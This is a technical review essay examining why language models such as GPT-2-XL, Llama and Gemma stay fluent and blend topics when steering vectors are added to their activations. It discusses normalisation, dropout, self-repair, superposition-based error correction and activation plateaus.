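Heimersheim showed in 2024 that a trained model can learn to work without LayerNorm. LayerNorm's divisor σ varies little between ordinary texts, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, so he replaced it with a constant in GPT-2-small. Replacing it everywhere at once broke the model irreparably. When he replaced it in steps and trained the model between them, on about 500 million tokens in total, the final loss was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm.

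On most ordinary tokens, LayerNorm divides by a nearly constant number, so it is nearly linear. It becomes strongly nonlinear when someone adds a vector large enough to change the activation's length. The small loss from removing LayerNorm on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about its importance for steering.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to every size of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. After the same amount of extra training, GPT-2-XL had a loss of 2.505 without LayerNorm and 2.480 with it. They concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". A later version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, says only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

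One of their results suggests that normalisation does protect a model from unusual inputs. On the Pile, a broad collection of text, GPT-2-XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.44 for the original. The median losses were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a few extreme failures caused the high average. These failures occurred in sequences with tokens, such as control characters, that were absent from the text used for the extra training. After the researchers removed such sequences, the averages were 2.40 and 2.37. The smaller models did not fail in this way.

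Other researchers have trained transformers without normalisation from the start. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with the function

DyT(x) = γ · tanh(αx) + β,

where the model learns α, and tanh squeezes each entry separately into the range from −1 to 1. They trained Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and the final losses were within 0.01 of those with RMSNorm. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) introduces a similar squashing function that outperforms both DyT and normalisation on images, speech and DNA.

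These functions also limit the size of a layer's input, but they act on each entry separately. If α is 0.5 and an entry of the original activation is 1, tanh returns 0.46 even when the steering vector is large only in other entries, whereas LayerNorm would shrink this entry along with the rest. But if the steering vector adds 10 to the entry itself, tanh returns almost exactly 1 whether the original value was 1 or 2, so the difference between them is practically lost.

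Removing the limit altogether makes training difficult. In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026), a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights became unstable when trained without LayerNorm, mainly because the attention scores in its deep layers became extremely sensitive to changes in the stream. Normalising only the inputs to the queries and keys kept training stable, but the final loss was 3.21 to 3.23 instead of 3.03 to 3.06. The feed-forward parts of that model read the stream at its full size.

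There appears to be no published test of activation addition on any of these models. The closest experiment is in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, a write-up of work from 2025. It used two prompts that differed only in the last word, gradually replaced the activation at that word with the one from the other prompt, and measured how the output changed. A GPT-2 model without LayerNorm gave almost the same curves as GPT-2-Large with it, so at least some mixtures affect both models in the same way. But the experiment kept the length of each mixture between the lengths of the two originals, so it did not test the oversized activations for which normalisation should matter most.

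Adding the wedding vector to GPT-2-XL without LayerNorm would be a better test. If the vector were ten times as long as the activation, the later layers would receive both at full size. If the model wrote fluently with a coefficient of 1 but failed at 10, where the ordinary model still succeeded, normalisation would explain how large an addition models tolerate, but not why they tolerate additions at all. If it failed even at 1, normalisation would matter more. If it succeeded at both, the rest of the network could handle large additions without normalisation.

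A successful result would still leave one doubt, because this model learned most of its weights before LayerNorm was removed and may have kept behaviour that depended on it. The model that normalises only its queries and keys does not have this problem, because it never had LayerNorm anywhere else.

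## Noise added during training

Layer normalisation limits the size of the input to later layers, but it does not prepare them for unfamiliar inputs. Dropout might prepare them, which is why it was one of the two ideas in circulation in 2023. Dropout randomly zeroes parts of a network's activations during training, so the network does better when it spreads information over many entries and can fill gaps. A vector from another text might then resemble the disturbances the network was trained to handle.

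### How dropout works

At each training step, dropout sets each entry of a vector h to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p:

h̃ᵢ = mᵢ · hᵢ / (1 − p), where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

With dropout at p = 0.5, the vector (2, 4, 1, 3) might become (4, 0, 0, 6) at one training step and (0, 8, 2, 0) at the next. Dividing the surviving entries by 0.5 keeps each entry's average at its original value. After training, the model runs without dropout.

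GPT-2 applies dropout to the output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer before that output joins the residual stream. This has the same effect as adding a random vector to the output. At dropout rate p, the squared length of this vector averages p/(1 − p) times that of the output, so at GPT-2's rate of 0.1 the vector is about a third as long as the output. Training therefore exposed GPT-2's layers to added vectors, but not to vectors from other texts.

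If dropout removes a random tenth of the entries at each training step, a network that stores a fact in one entry loses it in a tenth of the steps. If it spreads the fact evenly over 100 entries, it usually loses about a tenth of the signal and almost never all of it. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) argues that the incentive to spread facts out is limited, because the network needs only enough copies to survive the fraction of entries that dropout removes. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with dropout lost little training accuracy until the researchers had removed that fraction. When they removed more, networks trained on random labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on real labels, so the remaining robustness depended on what the network had learned.

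### Random gaps and structured additions

Dropout noise points in a new random direction each time, so it is usually almost perpendicular to the direction a layer reads. A layer that reads a concept from many entries can average this noise away, but it cannot average away a steering vector, which may have a large component along the direction the layer reads. Training with dropout therefore does not necessarily prepare a network for steering.

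Repair would also work against steering, because a network that treated the wedding vector as damage and removed it completely would write fluently about dogs and never mention weddings. Dropout could explain why the output stays fluent, but not why it blends the two topics, which requires later layers to use the added vector.

GPT-2-XL tolerates random noise. The researchers who steered it also added random vectors about as long as its ordinary activations, and the model did not break. But a model can tolerate noise without erasing it. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to identify which sentence's activations had been disturbed. Most models reached 90% accuracy even when that sentence had only three tokens. Disturbing only the first third of the layers gave slightly better results than disturbing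 all of them, so some trace of the noise must have survived the later layers.

### Which models had dropout

If tolerance depends on dropout, models trained without it should not tolerate activation addition. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, give GPT-2's dropout rate as 0.1 and note that Llama's developers report no dropout. *OPT* (2022), which describes a family of Meta models, specifies a rate of 0.1 everywhere except on the embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for its tokens. For GPT-J, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a rate of zero for the embeddings, the attention weights and the outputs that join the residual stream. The GPT-J configuration file uploaded by EricHallahan also sets the first two to zero. The GPT-J settings are indirect evidence because they describe the released model, not the training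 run.

Activation addition works in all four families. In the earlier experiments, task vectors raised the accuracy of GPT-J, which was trained without dropout. Turner and colleagues also steered an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion toward continuing film reviews with the opposite sentiment and continuing other prompts without toxic language. They used a separate model to measure the perplexity of the continuations, which rises as text becomes less fluent.

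| Test | Model | Score without and with steering | Perplexity without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative (share changed) | OPT | 0.175, 0.432 | 8.95, 24.2 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.138, 0.268 | 5.8, 8.6 |
| Negative to positive (share changed) | OPT | 0.445, 0.564 | 9.38, 20.95 |
| | Llama 3 | 0.417, 0.669 | 6.09, 15.2 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134, 0.112 | 8.9, 13.8 |
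| | Llama 3 | 0.114, 0.108 | 6.3, 6.7 |

OPT's text degraded more in the first and third tests, but steering also had a larger effect on OPT in those tests. In the second test, steering changed Llama 3 about twice as much as OPT, with perplexity rising by a similar proportion in both. Dropout gave OPT no visible advantage, although the two models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of dropout.

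### Self-repair without dropout

Evidence from GPT-2 gave some support to the idea that dropout teaches networks to repair themselves. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2-small chooses between two names when it completes a sentence. When the researchers disabled the three attention heads that contributed most to the right name, other heads took over, and the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%. The researchers suspected that dropout had produced these backup heads.

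In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without any form of dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original top answer.

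In one example, replacing the attention output at layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution accounted for 92% of the variance in the response.

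This experiment is close to activation addition, because replacing a layer's output a(x) with its output a(x′) on another prompt is the same as adding a(x′) − a(x) to the stream. The later layers therefore received a composed activation. A model without dropout kept much of its support for the original answer, as it must to stay fluent on the main text. McGrath and colleagues did not test whether the model also used the other prompt's content, which blending would require.

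Dropout may even be associated with less of one kind of correction, in which a layer partly reverses the previous layer's contribution. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared neighbouring layers' contributions to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Mistral, each layer tended to make this correction, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring contributions. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly.

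The two exceptions were GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Patrawala and colleagues tentatively attribute this to dropout, because Phi-3 follows the design of Llama 2 but adds dropout after the attention and feed-forward parts, as GPT-2 does. Two model families are too few to establish this, and the design does not show what dropout rate Phi's developers used. Still, if dropout caused error correction, one would expect the opposite pattern. GPT-2-XL can be steered without this kind of correction, so tolerance does not depend on it.

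### The same model with and without dropout

A fair test would change only the dropout rate. Liu and colleagues came close when they trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with dropout rates of 0 and 0.1. They then shuffled the right answers among factual questions of the same type and tried to make each version give the resulting false answers.

They used two editing methods. MEND changes the model's weights. ReFT leaves the weights alone and changes the activations at the first and last tokens in four layers, using the formula

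h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh),

where R contains four perpendicular directions. The method removes the activation's components along those directions and substitutes the values Wh + b, which it learns for each type of fact.

MEND succeeded more often in the version without dropout, and the difference was highly significant over five runs. Liu and colleagues think dropout makes a network store several independent copies of a fact, which are harder to change together. They found no significant difference with ReFT.

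The two results concern different kinds of robustness, and a network may have one without the other. Leaving normalisation aside, changing a matrix by ΔW alters its output by ΔW · h, which varies with the text, while adding a vector v to the activation alters the output by W · v, which is the same for every text. ReFT is the better comparison for steering, and there dropout made no measurable difference. But ReFT learns a separate edit for each model, so the edit could adapt to what that model tolerates, which a steering vector computed from a pair of prompts cannot do. The tests also measured only whether the edits worked, not how fluent the models remained.

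The same study helps explain why dropout has become rare. Liu and colleagues also trained Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights, and those trained without dropout predicted text better. Dropout mainly prevents a network from memorising its training data, which is a minor risk when the network sees each text only once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports a similar result for a small recurrent network, whose best loss was 5.9 without dropout and 6.5 with it.

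### Noise in gradients and arithmetic

Training without dropout still involves randomness. Each update uses a small batch of texts, so its gradient only estimates the gradient over all the training data. After every update, the early layers compute slightly different activations for the same text, and the later layers must work despite the shift. McGrath and colleagues speculate that updates occasionally break a component completely, which would act as a "natural dropout" and favor networks that can repair themselves.

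Every model in this section was trained with noise, so comparing their training recipes cannot test whether noise helps models tolerate combined activations. One could instead train otherwise identical models with different batch sizes and steer them all, since the random error in a gradient is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. The existing OPT models are unsuitable for this test because their batch sizes, which range from 0.5 to 4 million tokens, vary with model size.

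Rounding adds a much smaller disturbance. The 20-billion-weight model in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) had no dropout and used 16-bit arithmetic. The usual 16-bit format rounds an ordinary number by at most about 0.05%. A steering vector as long as the activation is about 2,000 times the size of the largest such error, so exposure to rounding errors during training can hardly explain why a model tolerates the vector.

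Some fine-tuning methods add random noise to the embeddings. This might make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, but the noise passes through all the earlier layers before it reaches the middle of the network, where a researcher would add a steering vector. OPT and GPT-J can both be steered, though neither had dropout on its embeddings.

### Injected computation errors

Hardware faults are another way to test robustness. A stray particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory or processor. In the 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives 32,768. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) simulated such faults in three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion weights, on 13 sets of questions and problems. Each trial flipped one bit in either an activation or a weight.

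Whether activation faults or weight faults did more harm depended on the task. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, average accuracy was 76.3% without faults. It fell to 73.4% when the fault hit an activation as the model produced its first answer token, but only to 75.8% when it hit a weight. On programming problems, with faults introduced while the model read the prompt, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% for activations and 38.2% for weights. A faulty activation directly affects one forward pass, while a faulty weight distorts every pass that follows, and this lasting distortion matters more when the answer is long.

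Huang and colleagues also varied which layer they disturbed. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy on ARC was 85.2% without disturbance, between 81.3% and 82.2% when they disturbed activations in any of the first 29 layers, and about 80.2% to 80.4% for the last three. The other models showed the same pattern. The researchers conclude that later layers partly correct the errors, and that errors near the end leave too few layers to do so.

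In GPT-2-XL, by contrast, steering vectors did the most damage to unrelated text when added in the first ten layers, even though this left the most layers for recovery. An early fault changes one number at random, while a steering vector changes the whole activation consistently, and later layers may build on that change instead of correcting it. If tolerance of steering were simply general robustness to errors, early additions should have done the least damage. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the experiments used different models and measures.

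### Whether noise is needed

Dropout is neither necessary nor sufficient for tolerance. GPT-J and Llama were trained without dropout and still tolerate activation addition. GPT-2-XL was trained with dropout throughout, but it broke down under some additions and was unaffected by others. Gradient noise is harder to rule out because every model is trained with it. Like dropout, it might explain why a model keeps working after a disturbance, but not why the model writes about weddings in response to one.

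Dropout could still help a model tolerate a wider range of additions. Liu and colleagues released their trained models, including Pythia versions with dropout rates of 0 and 0.3. A researcher could add the same kind of wedding vector to both, scaled to the same fraction of each model's activation length. If dropout helps, the version trained with it should stay fluent at larger fractions.

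## Error correction learned against the model's own interference

Language models also face noise that isn't deliberately added in training, because the directions for different concepts appear to overlap and each concept interferes with the readings of the others. A network that computes with overlapping directions must suppress this interference in every forward pass, with or without dropout. The same suppression might also remove much of the interference from another text's vector.

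### How overlapping directions create noise

A feature is a property of the text that a network represents, such as being about weddings. In feature superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This is unrelated to task superposition.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. One network compressed five features into two dimensions. When each feature was usually absent, the network spaced the five features' directions evenly around a circle, like the corners of a pentagon.

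Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31, so each feature leaks into its neighbours' readings. The network can remove the leak with a threshold: it subtracts a constant from every reading and sets negative results to zero. If each vector is 1.2 long and the constant is 0.45, the network recovers any single feature exactly. Features A to E below are in order around the pentagon.

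| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings when only A is present | 1.45 | 0.45 | −1.17 | −1.17 | 0.45 |
| After the threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readings when A and C are present | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.28 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| After the threshold | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method fails when A and C are present together. The network detects neither and outputs B, which is absent. The activation is the sum of the activations for A and C, and a threshold that corrects errors on ordinary inputs can cause errors on a combined input like this.

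Features interfere with each other less in larger spaces. Suppose that 100 features are present in a space with GPT-2-XL's 1,600 dimensions, each with a vector of length 1 in a random direction. Their sum has a length of about 10. Each one shifts the reading of an absent feature by about 0.025 in either direction, and the 100 shifts together typically come to about 0.25. A threshold of 0.5 would filter out about 98% of the absent features. Features that are present have readings near 1, so they usually pass.

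In this example, a random vector of length 10, as long as the activation itself, would also shift each reading by about 0.25, so it adds no more noise than the activation's own features do. Together, the two sources of noise raise the typical stray reading to 0.35, and about 8% of absent features pass the threshold instead of 2%. But a vector of length 10 along the wedding direction raises the wedding reading by 10, far above the threshold.

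A threshold on each feature, unlike training with dropout, could explain both fluency and blending, because it removes disturbances spread thinly over many features but lets concentrated ones through.

### Computing with overlapping features

Errors matter more when a network computes with features over many layers. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study a network that must detect whether both features are present in each possible pair of yes-or-no features. The obvious design needs one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Their design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron responds when at least two of them are present. A later layer checks a pair by averaging the neurons connected to both features. Some of these neurons also respond to other pairs, but this interference stays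 small if few features are present at once.

In a deep network, each step inherits the errors of the one before, and the total can grow exponentially. If every step doubled an initial error of 0.01, the error would pass 0.5 at the sixth step. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computing layers with correcting layers, each of which takes in the features with a small amount of interference and returns the same features with much less. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their network needs a width of about

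m^(2/3) · s²,

where m is the number of features and s is the largest number that can be present at once.

Adding the activations of two texts can double the number of features present. The proof would then require four times the width, so a guarantee that holds for each text separately may not hold for their sum. The theory predicts robustness to small errors, not to every combination of activations. It also assumes that each feature is either fully present or absent.

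The proof shows that networks could work this way, but not that training makes them do so. One standard toy model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this apparent ability to an unintended mixing of the inputs, and it vanished when they removed the mixing.

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports that a different training objective does produce computation in superposition. The usual loss squares each error, while this one raises it to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors far more than many small ones. With this loss, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Language models train on yet another loss, so neither result establishes whether they compute in superposition.

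### Plateaus around ordinary activations

If later layers correct errors, small changes to an activation should have almost no effect on the output. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) tested this prediction on GPT-2-small in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated early-layer activations from the last position of ten-token texts towards random directions, keeping the activations' length fixed. The model's predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. They found no such flat region when they started from an artificial activation made of random numbers.

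After layer normalisation, rotating an activation by 40° is equivalent to adding a perpendicular vector 0.84 times as long as the activation, and adding one of equal length rotates it by 45°. Many of the steering vectors used on GPT-2-XL are about as long as the activations they change, so the plateau is wide enough to matter for steering.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between two ordinary activations. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. They ran two prompts, recorded the activations A and B at the last position after the first layer, and replaced A with the mixture

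A + α · (B − A),

where α went from 0 to 1 in small steps. At each step they measured how far the final activation had moved from its original value.

In the smallest Qwen2 model, the result depended on how different the prompts were. When the two prompts were "The house at the end of the street was" followed by either "very" or "in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For prompts with similar endings, such as a cloud of "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues concluded that activations lie in stable regions with sharp boundaries, and that similar prompts share a region.

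They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books. The jump was sharper in larger models. Models with random weights showed an almost straight line, and the jump sharpened as training went on, so the plateaus come from training and not from the architecture alone. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-weight OLMo model than in the 7-billion-weight one.

In GPT-2-Large, *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* traces the plateaus to the feed-forward parts. Holding the output of these parts constant across all the mixtures removed the plateaus, while doing the same to the attention parts made little difference. The plateaus also became flatter, and the boundary steeper, with each additional layer between the mixing and the measurement. One would expect this if many layers each apply a weak threshold, but it does not show that the thresholds exist to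 remove interference.

A commenter on the 2024 report argued that the plateaus need not be related to superposition. A model that predicts well must give similar outputs for similar texts, so its output should be fairly flat around any ordinary activation. Heimersheim accepted that superposition might not be the cause but thought some kind of error correction was still needed to explain the results.

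The same report also found that rotating an activation towards another real activation changed the output sooner than rotating it towards a random direction. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, introduced a better choice of random directions for such comparisons, and Heimersheim then said that this choice might explain much of the difference. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the correction distinguishes signal from noise than it would otherwise be.

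Another test used activations assembled entirely from directions that a sparse autoencoder had learned. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that these did not have plateaus around them as real activations do. A steered activation differs from these because it still contains the whole original, but the result is a reason not to assume that a composed activation has the same protection as an ordinary one.

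### Single features and mixtures of features

To correct interference, the network must preserve features while suppressing everything else, which requires more than general robustness. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* by comparing single feature directions with mixtures of two.

They rotated an activation a towards a direction d by the formula

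a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · d,

where |a| is the length of a, and d has length 1 and is perpendicular to a. The result has the same length as a at every angle α, so only its direction changes. In the main experiment they did this at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with 9 billion weights, at the last position of 30 five-token texts. They then measured how far the activation at layer 40, the second-to-last layer, had moved.

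The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement passes a threshold. For each pair of directions, the researchers set the threshold at half of the largest movement that the less effective direction could produce. They found the angles α₁ and α₂ for the two directions, then the angle α for mixtures of them, cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂. Finally, they chose the exponent p that best fitted

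(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1.

If p is 2, a mixture breaks the plateau at the same size as a single direction, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each one. If p is larger, the mixture must be larger. For an even mixture of two directions with equal plateau-breaking angles, the formula reduces to

sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

At p = 2.4 this ratio is 1.06, so breaking the plateau with the even mixture takes a perturbation about 6% larger than with either direction alone, measured by the sine of the angle. If each direction alone broke the plateau at 30°, the mixture would break it at 32°. If each feature had a separate threshold, p would be infinite and the perturbation would have to be 41% larger.

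The candidate features included 33 contrastive directions, which are average differences between paired prompts. Many steering vectors are computed the same way. These directions covered concepts such as wealth, gender and tense, as well as ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Other candidates came from a sparse autoencoder and from MELBO, a method that searches for directions with a large effect on later layers. For comparison, the researchers used random directions, averages of differences between unrelated texts, and principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The last column below gives the formula's result for the median p.

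| Type of direction | Mean p | Median p | Extra size for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.30 | 5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.19 | 3% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.16 | 3% |
| Differences of unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.97 | −0.5% |

Differences between unrelated texts are the most useful comparison because they are made in the same way as the contrastive directions but have no shared concept. When the researchers gradually turned the contrastive directions towards random ones, p fell from about 2.4 to 2. Contrastive directions also gave mean values of p between 2.24 and 2.63 in five other models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families, and when the researchers changed the layer, the position, the source of the texts or the measure of the effect.

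Raising the exponent p above 2 removes a limit on how many features the model can favour over everything else. At p = 2, the model's response depends on a matrix with at most as many independent directions as the residual stream has dimensions, so it cannot favour more features than that.

The researchers checked their method on a small network designed to remove noise from its input, with 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 features whose directions they knew exactly. The true directions gave values of p from 3 to 3.4. In one example, two single features broke the plateau at sizes of about 4.1 to 4.3, an even mixture at 4.70, and random directions at 5.93. Directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones gave only 2.3 to 2.6, so the low values in language models might be due to imperfect estimates of their features. The test confirms that the method can detect error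 correction, but it doesn't show that training produces it, because the small network had random weights, with only its scale and sparsity tuned to the task.

An effect of 5% is small, and other explanations remain possible. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that ordinary activations may lie on a curved surface, and that later layers may push anything slightly off this surface back onto it without treating features as fixed directions. They also searched for directions with a high p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their results on stable regions, so the replication in five other families is important.

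### How injected vectors fade

If later layers correct an added vector, its effect should shrink from layer to layer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added vectors for concepts such as origami and betrayal to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then compared the stream with and without the addition. Over the following layers, the cosine similarity between the two versions returned towards 1, and the difference along the injected direction decayed exponentially.

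This difference can shrink only if later layers write in the direction opposite to the vector. Patrawala and colleagues found that layers often do this to the contribution of the layer before them. But a vector can fade without its content being lost. For example, a layer might respond to a wedding vector by adding a vector in a different direction that raises the score for "bride", and then remove the original.

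The model did use the injected vectors before they faded. Hahami and colleagues added a vector to one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. Accuracy reached 88% when they added the vector at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing. In a version with five sentences, all 32 attention heads at layer 3 increased their attention most to the sentence with the vector in every trial. The answer then formed gradually, with a readout of the last position's activation giving the right sentence 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20.

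Accuracy fell to chance or below when Hahami and colleagues added the vector at layer 11 or later. They attribute this partly to the vector fading and partly to the lack of remaining layers. The second reason is more convincing, because a vector added late passes through fewer layers that could weaken it.

These results fit the earlier finding that additions at the front of a prompt usually leave the text coherent, because attention can copy the useful content to later positions while the altered positions recover.

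### The random-vector test on GPT-2-XL

Turner and colleagues added random vectors to GPT-2-XL's activations before layer 20, matching the length of the "Anger" minus "Calm" steering vector at each position, and the model kept writing normally. When they made the random vectors ten times longer, the content shifted, and the model began to call the film character Shrek "she", but the text stayed about as coherent as before.

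They also ran dozens of prompts with each kind of vector and measured the KL divergence from the model's ordinary predictions. The random vector changed the predictions more than the anger vector did. This seems to contradict the 2026 experiment on Gemma, in which rotating towards the wealth or gender direction had a larger effect than rotating towards random ones for at least 63% of the texts at every angle.

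| | GPT-2-XL | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer of the change | before layer 20 of 48 | layer 2 |
| Position | first two tokens after the start marker | last token |
| Size | about as long as the activation | a range of angles |
| Effect measured on | next-token probabilities | activation at layer 40 |

The choice of measure alone could reverse the order. If a prompt gives the model little opportunity to express anger, the anger vector may greatly change the activations in later layers without changing the next-token prediction. This would increase the distance at layer 40 but not the KL divergence. Position also matters, because only a change at the last token affects the prediction directly.

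The vector's size may also be a reason. Adding a vector as long as the activation rotates the activation by about 45°, slightly beyond the plateau in GPT-2-small. In the earlier example with 1,600 dimensions, a random vector of this length pushed four times as many absent features over the threshold. A random vector could therefore disturb many predictions slightly, while the anger vector strongly affects only a few. In Gemma, however, the random directions did not overtake the features at large angles.

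Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's checks with other layers, positions and measures show that p stays above 2. This does not resolve the conflict, because p compares features with mixtures of features after correcting for how sensitive the model is to each feature. p could be above 2 even if random vectors had larger effects than both. The GPT-2-XL result is therefore compatible with p > 2, but it counts against the broader claim that models always respond more to features than to noise. Running both tests on the same model would show which differences in method matter.

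### A switch instead of a blend

Plateaus explain why the output stays fluent better than they explain why it blends both inputs. Adding one whole state to another with a coefficient of 1 gives a vector in the same direction as their average, which is the midpoint of the path that Janiak and colleagues followed from A to B. For dissimilar prompts, the output along this path stays close to that of one prompt and then jumps to that of the other. A small change in the coefficient near the midpoint should therefore switch the model from one text to the other, with hardly any range in which the output reflects both.

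Training makes this problem worse. In untrained models, the output changes almost linearly from one result to the other, although neither result is meaningful. As the model learns to write sensible text, this steady change becomes a jump. Plateaus may therefore make composed activations safer but blends less likely.

Some of the earlier results look like switches. For example, some FLAN-T5 mixtures at a coefficient of 1 showed no trace of the added question. But other mixtures at the same coefficient blended both questions, and averaging let Llama 3.1 answer most of the questions in the countries game. In GPT-2-XL, the wedding vector's effect at layer 16 grew steadily as the coefficient rose from 0 to 3, with no sign of a flat region followed by a jump.

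The number of remaining layers may account for part of the disagreement. The plateau experiments usually mix activations in the first few layers, so the rest of the network can sharpen the boundary. In the countries game, the researchers combined activations after layer 26 of 32. The similarity of the combined inputs may also matter. *Superposed Decoding* averages drafts that often differ by a single word, and these probably lie in the same stable region, where the output changes almost linearly.

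Separate thresholds for separate features would also allow blending. If the dog reading is already above its threshold, adding a wedding vector can push the wedding reading above its own threshold without turning off the dog feature. In one example of blending, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma towards both poverty and femaleness on the prompt "The other day I met someone who", using a single 30° rotation at layer 2, and the model wrote about a homeless woman.

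But fully separate thresholds would not produce a single jump between two whole texts. The activations of unrelated texts may differ in hundreds of features, and the path between them should cross the thresholds at many different points. The output would then change in many small steps and look gradual, so something must make many of these features switch together to produce a single jump.

Competition between predictions is one possible explanation. In the plateau experiments, the two activations come from the last positions of different prompts, so they favour different next words, such as "quiet" and "a", and the model can write only one. Topics don't exclude each other in this way, because a sentence can be about both dogs and weddings. If competition is the reason, models should switch when two texts require incompatible next words and blend when one text adds something the other leaves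 open, such as the city where Alice is.

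## Diverse training text and features that work in any context

A wedding vector can blend into a prompt about dogs only if the later layers process it much as they process weddings in a text about brides. The variety of the training text may cause this. Text combines topics, tones, languages and facts in far more ways than a model can memorise, so a model with limited capacity should do better with features that its layers write and read in the same way in any context. Such features would then also work in combinations that never occurred in training.

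### Counting combinations

Suppose every text has 20 attributes, such as topic, tone and tense, each with 10 possible values. This gives 10²⁰ combinations. GPT-2's eight million training documents would include fewer than one in ten trillion of them, and GPT-2-XL's 1.5 billion weights could not store a separate response to each. But if an activation is the sum of one vector per attribute, 200 vectors can represent every combination.

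Pairs of values are much easier to cover, because there are only 19,000 and each document contains 190. If the values were evenly mixed, each pair would occur in about 80,000 of the eight million documents. Training could therefore cover every pair many times but almost none of the full combinations.

Real training data does not combine concepts evenly. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) checked which adjectives occur with which nouns in LAION-400M, a large set of captioned images. Most of the possible pairs never occurred, and plausible ones such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. A model has to generalise to handle the missing pairs, but training never penalises it for handling them badly.

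### Whether limited capacity is the reason

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied small feed-forward networks on artificial tasks. Each task combines a few modules from a fixed set, and the network receives an input and a description of the task. The number of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of modules per task, so memorising them all would take exponentially many neurons. They prove that a general solution needs neurons only in proportion to the number of modules.

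In their experiments, however, larger networks generalised better to new tasks. If a shortage of neurons prevented memorising, larger networks should have memorised more and generalised less. A network also needs to memorise only the tasks in its training set, which may be a tiny part of the whole family. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training tends to find simple solutions even when there is room for complicated ones, but they have not proved that it must find a general solution.

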